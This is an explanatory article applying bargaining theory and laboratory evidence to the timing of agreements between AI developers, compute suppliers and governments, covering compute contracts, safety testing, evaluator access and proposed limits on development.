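# How the timing of negotiations affects the terms of AI agreements

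## The agreements, the parties and what gives each side leverage

AI developers, their computing suppliers and governments make agreements with one another about chips and safety tests, and some proposed agreements would limit how far AI development may go. The same two parties might sign different terms in 2024, 2026 and 2028, because their bargaining positions change as AI capabilities grow. A developer that had one willing supplier in 2024 may have four by 2026, and a government that could once dictate conditions to a small company may later find that its own agencies rely on that company's models. A careful negotiator would therefore probably want to choose when talks begin.

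Whether the date really matters depends on what the parties are bargaining over, and on what each of them would do without a deal.

### Four kinds of agreement

In a compute supply agreement, a developer buys or rents computing power ("compute"), usually from a cloud company that owns the data centres and the chips in them. The two sides bargain over price, duration, exclusivity and exit, often all at once. Under its contract with Amazon, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036, must pay the difference if it uses less, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and promised it up to $15 billion in financing, which it releases as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. The parties can change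 such terms during a contract. Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, have already rewritten the exclusivity and revenue-sharing terms of theirs, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*.

Agreements on pre-release safety testing are between developers and governments. The developer hands over a model before the public can use it, and government staff check it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The parties can vary how early the government gets the model, how many safeguards the developer removes first, how long the arrangement lasts and who decides disputed results. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that by May 2026 all five major developers in the United States had voluntary agreements of this kind with CAISI,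 the Commerce Department's testing centre. The terms aren't always public. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Evaluation access is the right of a government or an outside evaluator to test a model, often before release and with safeguards reduced. It overlaps with pre-release testing, but the hard bargaining here is over what the evaluator gets to see and what it may publish afterwards. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the most advanced models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to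 internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access do narrower work and need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed with four outside assessors a month later. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Two rival developers therefore agreed to different levels of access within about five weeks of each other, which suggests that timing does not explain every difference in terms.

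Other governments can decide whether a deal on access happens. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

Limits on development are the most ambitious kind of agreement, and most of the detail about them comes from proposals. The parties would be governments, above all the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects that those two could bring in nearly all other states, and that every signatory would want assurance that the others have no secret projects. The central term could be a cap on the compute that anyone may use to train a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier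 AI* (2026) points out that such a cap would slow AI but not stop it, because data and algorithms would keep improving. It adds that the parties could easily leave such an agreement, since raising the cap high enough would in effect end it.

The parties can also negotiate inspection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposed US-China pause in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. The two governments have reported much less so far. The US Treasury Secretary said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this agreement, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

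### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is whatever raises a party's share of the gains from an agreement. Its main sources are a good alternative if talks fail, the ability to wait longer than the other side, and the right to make the final offer.

A developer's most distinctive source of leverage is a capability lead, because customers and government agencies that want abilities only its model has cannot get them elsewhere. Such leads can be short. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* describes OpenAI slipping behind Anthropic in 2026 by some measures, then regaining momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts. Revenue also helps, because a developer with money coming in can hold out for better terms and has less need of a supplier that also finances it.

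Alternative suppliers matter for the same reason. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Using several suppliers should make it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. But Anthropic still relies on some of its compute suppliers to reach customers. Mint also reports that 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

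Suppliers gain leverage from scarcity. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds the compute available to it, and a buyer in that position cannot easily walk away from a seller. Electric power is scarce too. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had struck a deal worth about $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not verify this, as CNA noted in *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. If the report is right, Anthropic was willing to spend heavily to avoid depending on a limited power supply that others control.

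A developer that signs long computing contracts makes its supply more secure but gives up some of its freedom to walk away. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), but it warned investors that the contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or not arrive at all if its suppliers lose their own financing. Its customers, meanwhile, can often cut their use or leave with little notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) stress in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

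Governments get leverage from law, procurement, export controls and the threat of regulation. Procurement can be a crude form of pressure. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and the administration set out a six-month phase-out of government use of its tools. Anthropic's lawsuits over this were still open in May. Export controls give Washington leverage over both foreign developers and domestic chip sellers, because it restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, such as those of Nvidia's H200 processors.

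The threat of regulation is harder to observe, but it may matter most for agreements that are formally voluntary. One day before the testing agreements of May 2026 became public, there were reports that the White House was considering compulsory pre-release review. That doesn't show that developers signed because of the threat, and the negotiations had presumably lasted longer than a day. Still, voluntary testing is more attractive to a developer when the alternative might be compulsory testing.

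These positions can change quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.58 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Revenue in those six months was about 42 times the total for 2024. Growth can also stall. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

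Revenue is only a rough measure of leverage, and it works better for some relationships than others. It seems clear that Anthropic could press a government or a small customer harder in 2026 than in 2024. It is much less clear whether it could press Amazon harder, because Anthropic's need for chips grew along with its income. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five compute deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, compared with annualized revenue of $81 billion at the end of October.

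### How bargaining theory splits a deal

Bargaining theory quantifies these considerations. A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the talks end without an agreement. For a developer negotiating with a government over testing, that might mean releasing the model untested and risking harsher rules later. The surplus is the total value of an agreement to both parties minus the sum of their disagreement payoffs. If the surplus is zero or less, the parties have no reason to sign.

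A party's payoff if talks fail often depends on people outside the talks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but would slow development only if the whole industry does. That position makes sense if a developer that slows alone loses ground to its rivals, since the value of restraint to each company then depends on what the others have agreed to.

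The standard rule for dividing the surplus comes from the mathematician John Nash. As *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) summarises it, Nash's solution of 1950 picks the agreement that maximizes the product of each party's gain over its disagreement payoff. Suppose the parties can divide the value of a deal as freely as money. Write S for the surplus and g for one party's gain, so that the other party gains S − g. The product g × (S − g) is largest when g is exactly half of S, and so:

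a party's share = its disagreement payoff + half the surplus

Suppose a developer and a government are negotiating a deal worth 100 a year. In year one the developer is weak, with a disagreement payoff of 10, while the government's is 50. The surplus is 100 − 10 − 50 = 40. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, so the developer gets 30 and the government gets 70. Moving 5 from the government to the developer would change their gains from 20 each to 25 for the developer and 15 for the government, and the product of those gains would drop from 400 to 375.

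By year two the developer has pulled ahead and the payoffs have swapped:

| | Developer's disagreement payoff | Government's disagreement payoff | Surplus | Developer's share | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Year two | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |

The deal produces the same surplus in year two as in year one, but the parties divide it differently.

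With the total fixed at 100, the developer's share is 50 plus half the amount by which its disagreement payoff exceeds the government's. A party therefore gains as much from a fall in the other side's payoff as from an equal rise in its own, which is how a threat of regulation can work. Suppose that in year two the government credibly threatens rules that would cut the developer's disagreement payoff from 50 to 30, while the government's stays at 10. The surplus grows to 60, the developer's share falls from 70 to 60, and the government's share rises from 30 to 40.

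An equal split of the surplus is an assumption. A party that is more patient or makes the final offer may get more than half. The economist Ehud Kalai's 1977 version allows for this by weighting the gains by bargaining power. If the developer always took 70% of the surplus, it would get 38 in year one and 78 in year two. These shares differ from an equal split, but the increase between the years is still 40.

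Equilibrium, a weaker idea than Nash's formula, supports a similar conclusion. In an equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose each side writes down a demand in secret, and the deal goes ahead only if the two demands add up to 100 or less. In year one, demands of 30 and 70 are an equilibrium, because a party that asked for more would wreck the deal and fall back on 10 or 50, and one that asked for less would get less. The same is true of 45 and 55, and of any other pair that adds up to 100 and leaves both sides at least as well off as they would be without a deal. These agreements give the developer between 10 and 50 in year one and between 50 and 90 in year two. So even someone who doubts Nash's formula should expect the developer to do no worse in the second year, and probably better.

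Dividing 100 units of value is a simplification. Real parties argue over redactions, minimum spending and who may inspect a data centre, and some of those terms can't be split. The example does capture the intuition behind the question about 2024, 2026 and 2028, which is that a developer whose position is improving should stall and a government whose position is weakening should hurry. In the example, the two sides sign a separate deal each year, but they could instead sign one contract at the start that covers both years. The next section tests whether timing still seems to affect the terms if they do.

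## Why timing would not matter if every promise could be kept

Suppose the developer and the government in the example negotiate one contract in year one that covers both years, and neither can get out of it later.

The terms depend on what happens if the talks fail in year one. The developer would get 10 that year and the government 50. They would resume talks in year two, when the developer could get 70 and the government 30, so each side would end up with 80 over the two years. A contract for both years is worth 200, so the surplus is 200 − 80 − 80 = 40. Each side gets its 80 plus half the surplus, or 100.

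| | Developer, both years | Government, both years |
|---|---|---|
| A separate deal each year | 30 + 70 = 100 | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| One two-year contract, signed in year one | 80 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| No deal until year two | 10 + 70 = 80 | 50 + 30 = 80 |

The developer is weak when it signs the two-year contract, but the terms already reflect the leverage it will have in year two. The government can't use its early advantage to lock in 70 a year, because the developer would then get only 60 over the two years, and it could get 80 by waiting until year two to sign. Waiting is still worse for the developer than signing the contract, which gives it 100, because the parties would lose the 40 of surplus that a deal would have created in year one.

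The result still holds under some changes to the example. If the parties expected that failed talks would never resume, each would get 60 over the two years without a deal. The surplus would be 80, and each side would still get 100 from the contract. Unequal bargaining power doesn't change the result either. A developer that always took 70% of the surplus would get 116 from either two one-year deals (38 + 78) or one two-year contract.

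Timing can still change a contract's terms. A deal that covers only year two gives the developer 70, compared with 30 from year one. But the developer could have had that 70 in year two even if it had also signed a deal in year one, so the better terms don't by themselves show that it gained by waiting. One would also have to count what the developer gave up in the meantime.

### What the example assumes

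The result rests on five assumptions, and every one of them can fail.

- Promises are binding. Suppose the contract gives each side 50 a year. In year two the developer could get 70 by reopening it, which would leave the government with 50 + 30 = 80, no more than it would have had without a deal in year one.
- The parties share the same beliefs about the future. Both expect their disagreement payoffs to swap in year two, whereas real parties may disagree about who will be ahead.
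- The parties can pay each other freely, so a high payment in one year can make up for a low one in another. A government agency may be unable to do this if it can't commit money beyond its current budget. Some terms, such as access to a model's internals, are also hard to exchange for money.
- The total value is fixed. Cooperation creates 100 a year whenever the parties sign, although in practice a deal may be worth more if they wait until they know what they need.
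- The deal itself does not alter anyone's leverage. The developer's disagreement payoff in year two is 50 whether or not it cooperated in year one. But a developer that buys compute in year one can use it to train a better model, and a government that gets early access to models can learn to test them with less help. A binding contract protects the parties against such shifts only until it expires.

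### How later leverage gets into the first offer

Nash's formula gives a division without describing how the parties reach it. Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). One party proposes a division of a fixed total, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes its own proposal in the next round. They take turns until one of them accepts.

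Both parties lose from delay because each would rather have its share sooner. The symbol δ (delta) stands for a party's patience. A party with a δ of 0.95 values 1 received a round later the same as 0.95 received now.

Let x₁ be the share that party 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and x₂ the share that party 2 keeps when it does. If party 2 rejects an offer, it can keep x₂ one round later, which is worth δ₂ × x₂ to it now. Party 1 must therefore offer party 2 that much, and has no reason to offer more. The same reasoning applies when party 2 makes the offer, and so:

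x₁ = 1 − δ₂x₂

x₂ = 1 − δ₁x₁

Putting the second equation into the first gives the share of whichever party goes first:

x₁ = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If party 1 goes first with a δ of 0.95 and party 2 has a δ of 0.90, party 1 gets 0.10 / 0.145, or about 0.69 of the total. It would still get about 0.66 if party 2 went first, so in this case patience affects the split much more than who goes first. The split also depends on how delay hurts the parties. Rubinstein found that if each party instead loses a fixed amount for each round of talks, party 1 gets everything when it loses less per round than party 2.

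In equilibrium, party 2 accepts the first offer, so neither side waits. The terms still reflect what each side would have lost by waiting. The same logic applies in the two-year contract, where the developer gets 100 because it could have held out for 80.

Rubinstein's formula comes from a stationary model, in which the bargaining situation is the same in every round. AI negotiations aren't stationary, since a developer may be short of cash one year and rich the next. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, extended the model to parties whose patience changes from round to round. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the model still has only one equilibrium, in which the parties agree at once.

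This result is more fragile when the parties can hurt each other while they negotiate, as the Pentagon arguably did when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) lets each party's payoff during a disagreement depend on what both of them do in the meantime, and shows that the model can then have several equilibria. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Robert Powell, 2004) points out that the wasteful equilibria in such models exist alongside efficient ones that would leave the parties better off, so the parties could still settle early, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

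### When both sides gain by waiting

Delay may be sensible if the total value can change. Merlo and Wilson (1995), in *A Stochastic Model of Sequential Bargaining with Complete Information*, studied bargaining in which the size of the total and the order of the offers vary randomly over time. Merlo and Tang (2011), in *Identification and Estimation of Stochastic Bargaining Models*, restate the rule that the parties sign only if today's total is at least as large as the total they can expect from waiting, after discounting for the delay.

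Suppose a developer and a cloud company could create 100 units of value by committing now to a data centre designed around this year's chips, or 130 by waiting a year and designing it around the next generation. Both consider 1 unit received next year to be worth 0.9 today. Waiting is worth 117 today, so both can gain by delaying the deal. If the later total were only 105, waiting would be worth 94.5 and they should sign now. The two options are equal when the later total is about 111.

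Waiting can be the better choice even if the growth is uncertain. If next year is the last chance to sign, and the total is equally likely to be 150 or 90, the expected total is 120 and waiting is worth 108. The parties should wait, although they have a 50% chance of regretting it.

Leverage does not affect this test. Merlo and Tang explain that the right to make the offer changes how the parties divide the total but not when they agree. When the later total is 105, the party that makes the offer today gets what waiting would be worth to it plus the extra 5.5 gained by signing now. The parties would sign today whichever of them made the offer. They choose the same date that a single owner of the whole total would choose.

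If the AI industry is growing and the extra value will arrive whatever the signing date, the parties can sign a contract now that covers it. Waiting makes sense only when signing early would reduce that value, for example by forcing them to fix the design of the data centre too soon.

Powell connects this model to bargaining over benefits that arrive year after year. If each total stands for the value of all future benefits, then signing commits the parties to a way of dividing them. Powell notes that when two parties can transfer value freely, the equilibrium is always efficient, so they delay only when delay adds value. This is probably the closest formal counterpart to the two-year contract, and it relies on the same two conditions, binding promises and unrestricted payments.

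### Leverage that rises and falls

A developer may also expect to gain or lose bargaining power while the total to be divided stays the same. *A continuous-time model of bilateral bargaining* (Ortner, 2019) models how such fluctuations affect the outcome of negotiations. The model has a single equilibrium, which matches the outcome of round-by-round bargaining when the parties can make offers very often.

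A simpler example shows why future power matters so much. Two parties bargain over 100, and a lottery decides who makes the offer in each round. The developer has a 20% chance of making the offer in round one and an 80% chance in every later round. Both parties have a δ of 0.9.

From round two onwards, the developer can expect 80 and the government 20. In round one, a developer that wins the lottery must offer the government 0.9 × 20 = 18, and keeps 82. If the government wins, it must offer the developer 0.9 × 80 = 72. The developer's expected payoff in round one is therefore:

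0.2 × 82 + 0.8 × 72 = 74

The developer is in a weak position when it signs but still expects nearly three-quarters of the total. If it waited a round until its position was strong, it would get 80, which is worth 72 now, so it does better to sign. In effect, the terms give a weight of 10% to today's balance of power and 90% to everything after it.

The same arithmetic works against a party whose advantage is brief. If the developer had an 80% chance of making the offer in round one and a 20% chance in every later round, it could expect only 26. So it helps to ask how long an advantage will last as well as how large it is. *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2009) separately defines the durability of bargaining power for its own model. A developer that leads its rivals by a few months shouldn't expect the lead to improve its terms much in a ten-year compute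 contract, at least if the supplier also expects the lead to disappear.

A similar result holds in wage bargaining. During a strike, the firm may hire replacement workers, the strikers may find temporary jobs, and inventories or strike funds may run out, so each side's payoff without a deal keeps changing. *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) found that the wage they settle on depends largely on these payoffs in the long run rather than the short run. In the paper's model, the two sides may not settle at once, because the union is unsure how much the firm is willing to pay. Disputes last longer if their costs grow in the long run.

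All of this assumes that agreements don't affect the parties' future power. In an extension of an earlier model, *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power* (Ortner, 2013) lets the policies that two parties adopt affect how much power each has after the next election. Long periods of gridlock can then arise when the election is soon and the parties have similar power. A developer and a government could plausibly get stuck in the same way over a deal that would decide which of them is stronger a year later.

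### Whether people bargain this way

Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of patience in a laboratory. They recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, and had pairs of them divide $50 by alternating offers. Each rejected offer carried a 25% chance that the game would end with nothing for either student. It also postponed the money from any later agreement, by a week for some students and a month for others. Both members of a pair knew both delays. All the bargaining took place in one sitting, so the students waited only for their money. Each student played ten games and received the payoff from one of them, chosen at random.

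Students with the weekly delay could be more patient, and they asked for more. Their opening demands averaged 54.1% of the money, compared with 52.1% for the students with the monthly delay who bargained against them. The difference in the pattern of demands was statistically significant, but the averages differed by $1 out of $50. In the last five games, the averages were 54.7% and 51.5%, a wider gap but still a small one. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits.

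Going first was worth more than being patient. Students with the weekly delay asked for 54.1% when they opened, but opponents who opened offered them only 47.9% on average. Opening demands were still lower than Rubinstein's formula implies. The 25% risk of losing everything is equivalent to a δ of 0.75 for both students, which alone would give the first proposer 57%, but the average opening demand across all the games was 53%.

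The patience advantage also seems to depend on who can get money immediately. When the researchers postponed every payment by an extra week, including payments from first-round agreements, both groups asked for 53.2% on average, and their demands no longer differed significantly. In other games, both students faced weekly delays, but one had to wait an extra week for any payment. That student asked for 53.3%, while the other asked for 51.9%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to money that is available now. Students who could be paid that day were in a hurry to agree, so their opponents asked for more.

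The finding has some support from another laboratory. *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments* (Heggedal and McKay, 2024) compared several ways of making delay costly, including the Irvine experiment's method with deadlines of two or three rounds in place of random breakdowns. Kim and colleagues report that the results on patience matched their own.

This is decent evidence that patience helps, and equally good evidence that a norm of splitting things evenly can outweigh it. We don't know how far either result applies to companies and governments. Their negotiators answer to boards and ministers, and a 2% difference in a $100 billion contract would be worth $2 billion. Students also rejected about a quarter of first offers, whereas in the theory every first offer is accepted. Nobody's leverage changed from one year to the next, so the experiment doesn't test whether people would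 account for future leverage in an early deal, as assumed in the two-year contract.

### Why the benchmark is useful even though no AI agreement fits it

One could fairly object that no AI agreement meets these conditions. Governments change, companies run short of cash, people disagree about what models will be able to do in 2028, and a compute contract is often what makes a developer stronger. A theory that leaves these things out may seem of little use to a negotiator.

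The objection would be decisive if the benchmark were a forecast. Its use is in diagnosis. Growing leverage alone does not make waiting profitable, so anyone who thinks that a developer should stall has to explain which assumption fails. The answer matters, because different failures affect timing in different ways:

| What fails | Likely effect on timing |
|---|---|
| Binding promises | The declining party may reject a long deal, or act alone before its leverage disappears |
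| Shared beliefs | Each side may hold out because it expects better terms later |
| Free payments | The parties may sign short deals, so that each deal reflects the leverage of its own date |
| A fixed total value | Both sides may gain by waiting if the total grows, or by hurrying if it shrinks |
| Leverage that the deal does not alter | A party may delay or refuse a deal that would strengthen the other side |

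Suppose talks between a developer and a government have stalled for a year. If both are waiting because a later deal would create more value, an outsider who pushed them to sign would make them worse off. If each expects to be the stronger party next year, evidence about where the technology is heading could help them agree. If a budget rule stops the government from paying in advance, changing the rule might be enough to end the delay. The delay could look much the same from outside in all three cases, so an outsider has to find out what the parties expect and what they can promise.

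Several assumptions can also fail at once and favor different timing. A government might want to wait until its staff know how to test a new kind of model, but feel it has to settle quickly because the developer will soon be too strong to need an agreement. Settling quickly makes sense only if the agreement would still hold once the developer is stronger.

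## What a fast shift in power does to promises that cannot be enforced

The two-year contract worked because neither side could get out of it. If the developer can reopen it in year two, the government can count on only what the developer will want to pay by then, and the government knows this before it signs.

Instead of signing an agreement or waiting, the government can act alone, for example by passing a strict law or taking over the company. Its lock-in payoff is what it can secure this way, minus the costs. Acting alone destroys some of the value the parties could have shared, so some division of the full value would leave both better off. This makes it puzzling that they sometimes fail to agree on one.

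Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states keep fighting wars that cost both sides more than a settlement would. He found two main explanations that don't require anyone to be irrational. Leaders may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both sides prefer to war. This commitment problem can prevent a deal even when neither side has private information.

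### How a good deal falls apart

Suppose a company is weak this year but will be very strong next year, and a government could cripple it now. The company would gladly promise the government a large share of its profits for years. The government would like to accept, because crippling the company would destroy much of its value. But the government foresees that next year the company will have little to fear from it and no reason to keep paying. It can therefore count only on what the company hands over this year, plus the little that a strong company would concede later. If the government could secure more than that by crippling the company now, it will do so, and both will end up worse off than under the deal they wanted.

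The company may be entirely sincere. The trouble is that its promise has to survive a change in its own incentives.

The side gaining power also can't make up for an unenforceable promise by paying everything at once, because the profits arrive year by year. In a model of coups by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, which Powell summarises, a rich elite loses little by overthrowing a government of the poor majority during an economic crisis. To prevent a coup, the majority would have to promise low taxes for several years, because cutting this year's taxes to zero wouldn't be enough. But once the economy recovers, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, and the majority would raise taxes again. The elite therefore stages the coup during the crisis.

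Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that the same mechanism explains seemingly different kinds of war, including preventive wars against a rising rival, surprise attacks where striking first is an advantage, and conflicts over things that affect future power, as chips might.

Powell also pointed out that new evidence affects information problems and commitment problems differently. Learning more should bring two sides closer to a settlement if they are fighting because they misjudge each other, but it can start a fight if they have a commitment problem. His example is Britain in 1939, which became less willing to make concessions as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, a safety test showing that a developer is about to pull far ahead could make a government less willing to rely on the developer's promises.

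### How large a shift breaks the deal

In 2004, Powell turned this reasoning into a formal condition. B is the total value today of all present and future benefits. D is what the declining party can lock in now, R is what the rising party can lock in now, and R′ is what it expects to be able to lock in one period later. As before, δ is patience.

Next period, the rising party will reject any deal that gives it less than R′, because it could get R′ by acting alone. That is worth δR′ today. The declining party can therefore get at most B − δR′ from a deal that wastes nothing, and it will act now if it can lock in more than that:

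D > B − δR′

Adding δR′ to both sides and subtracting D and R gives Powell's condition:

δR′ − R > B − (D + R)

The left side is the expected rise in the rising party's lock-in payoff, with next period's payoff discounted. The right side is the surplus, with the lock-in payoffs as the disagreement payoffs. Powell proved that if the condition holds at some point along every path that avoids waste, every equilibrium is inefficient. This result is stronger than those from models where the parties can hurt each other during talks, because those models have efficient equilibria as well as wasteful ones.

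Suppose the total stream of benefits is worth 1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so each year's benefits are worth 0.1 in that year. The declining party can lock in 0.6 today and the rising party 0.2, which leaves a surplus of 0.2.

| Rising party's lock-in payoff next year | Discounted rise | Surplus | Most the declining party can get from a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 | Bargaining breaks down |
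| 0.4 | 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 | A deal is possible |

If the rising party's payoff jumps to 0.6, the declining party would expect only 0.46 even if the rising party handed over all of this year's 0.1, compared with 0.6 from acting alone. The declining party does better by acting alone once the rising party's payoff rises above about 0.44.

The condition can hold even when the jump is uncertain. If the rising party's payoff will either jump to 0.6 or stay at 0.2, the condition holds once the chance of a jump is above about 61%. A government could therefore have good reason to act against a possible breakthrough, even if it turns out that the breakthrough never happens.

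A deal is possible only in the second row, and only if the rising party shows a lot of restraint. Suppose the declining party could lock in 0.4 next year too, so that the surplus is still 0.2. If they then split the surplus equally, as in Nash's solution, each would get 0.5 from then on. All of this year's benefits plus that share would be worth 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 to the declining party today, so it would still rather act alone and get 0.6. The deal holds only if the rising party settles for less than a quarter of next year's surplus. A deal can therefore fail even when Powell's condition, which guarantees failure, doesn't hold.

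Anything that lets the rising party pay more up front makes a deal easier. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* gives access to capital markets and help from third parties as examples. In the first row of the table, the declining party is 0.14 short of what it needs. If the rising party could borrow 0.14 against its future income and pay it to the declining party now, it would still have 0.40 left, twice what it could lock in by itself today. The lender would need some way to make the rising party repay, so borrowing works best when courts enforce debts better than they enforce the original deal.

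Powell shows that bargaining is more likely to fail in a bad year, when the rising party has less to hand over. A developer that is short of cash before a major advance might be in this position, since it could offer a worried government little except promises.

How often real shifts are this large is an open question. In Powell's 1999 model of war, very patient states fight if the rising state's chance of winning grows in one round by more than the share of the benefits that war would consume. If each side would lose 10% of the total benefits by fighting, that chance would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points. Powell suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to reach this threshold, though he admitted that realistic numbers are hard to choose for such a simple model. He later added that a declining party can often offset part of the change by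 spending more on its own power.

### When the shift is gradual

The jump from 0.2 to 0.6 breaks the deal when it happens within one year. Suppose instead that the rising party's payoff grows by 0.1 a year for four years, while the declining party's falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The largest discounted rise in any one year is 0.27 − 0.2 = 0.07, well below the surplus of 0.2, so Powell's condition never holds.

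This isn't quite enough to show that a deal is possible, because the declining party can look further ahead than a year. It knows that the rising party will demand at least 0.6 in year four, which is worth 0.39 today. The same calculation for each year gives a series of limits on what the declining party can get:

| Year | Rising party's lock-in payoff | Value today | Most the declining party can get |
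|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 5, if growth continues | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

If the growth stops in year four, a deal is barely possible. The declining party takes all the benefits for four years and 40% of them afterwards, which is worth 0.61 today, slightly more than the 0.6 it could lock in. The slower shift helps because the rising party has more time to give up benefits before it becomes strong.

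If the growth continues for one more year, the declining party can get no more than 0.59, so it acts now. It can no longer collect enough in the early years to make up for what it will lose, even though the rise in year five is no faster than in the other years.

Krainin (2015) found more generally that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war. Powell's condition is therefore a poor guide to safety if one checks it only a year at a time. Two governments could agree on how much stronger a developer will be next year and still choose differently if only one of them expects progress to level off.

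Krainin also found that when a shift in power causes war, it may do so only after a delay. In a variation on the example, suppose the payoffs stay at 0.6 and 0.2 for a year, and then the rising party's payoff jumps to 0.6 in the following year. The declining party can keep 0.08 of the first year's benefits, leave 0.02 for the rising party so that it has no reason to act first, and then act a year later to lock in its 0.6. Waiting is worth 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62 today, which is more than the 0.6 it would get by acting at once. A year of cooperation with a rising developer is therefore weak evidence that a government will keep cooperating.

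### What experiments and politics show

Fearon's model implies that if one party is about to become much stronger, a longer future gives the other party more to lose by letting that happen. This testable implication goes against the common expectation that cooperation improves when the parties are likely to meet again.

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested this in a laboratory with 72 students. In each pair, student A proposed how to divide a prize of one point, worth a dollar. If student B accepted, they took their shares and might play another round. If B refused, each paid 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in round one and 70% from round two onwards, and both students knew this. Each round had a 70% chance of leading to another for half of the students and a 30% chance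 for the other half. Each student played all 11 others in the session once, then all of them again in the same order.

When the chance of continuing is 70%, B should refuse every first-round offer. Even if A gave up the whole prize in round one, B could expect about 1.56 points by accepting and 2.13 by refusing. When the chance of continuing is 30%, B should accept any offer of at least 0.73.

The second time through, when the students had some experience, B refused first-round offers at these rates:

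| First-round offers | 70% chance of another round | 30% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| 0.5 or more | 61% | 45% |
| 0.7 or more | 61% | 35% |

The difference across all offers was only suggestive (p = 0.08, one-sided), and the first time through, refusal rates were nearly the same, at 54% and 55%. The evidence is much stronger for generous offers, where refusal rates differed significantly both times.

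The theory predicted the direction of the effect correctly but the rates poorly. Students with a long future accepted 39% of the generous offers that, in theory, they should have refused, and students with a short future turned down about half of all offers. A also offered too little in the short games, with an average of 0.63 the second time through. Tingley also ran the long version with a game theory class, and students who had heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse. The confidence interval ran from −5 to 25, so this difference may have been due to chance.

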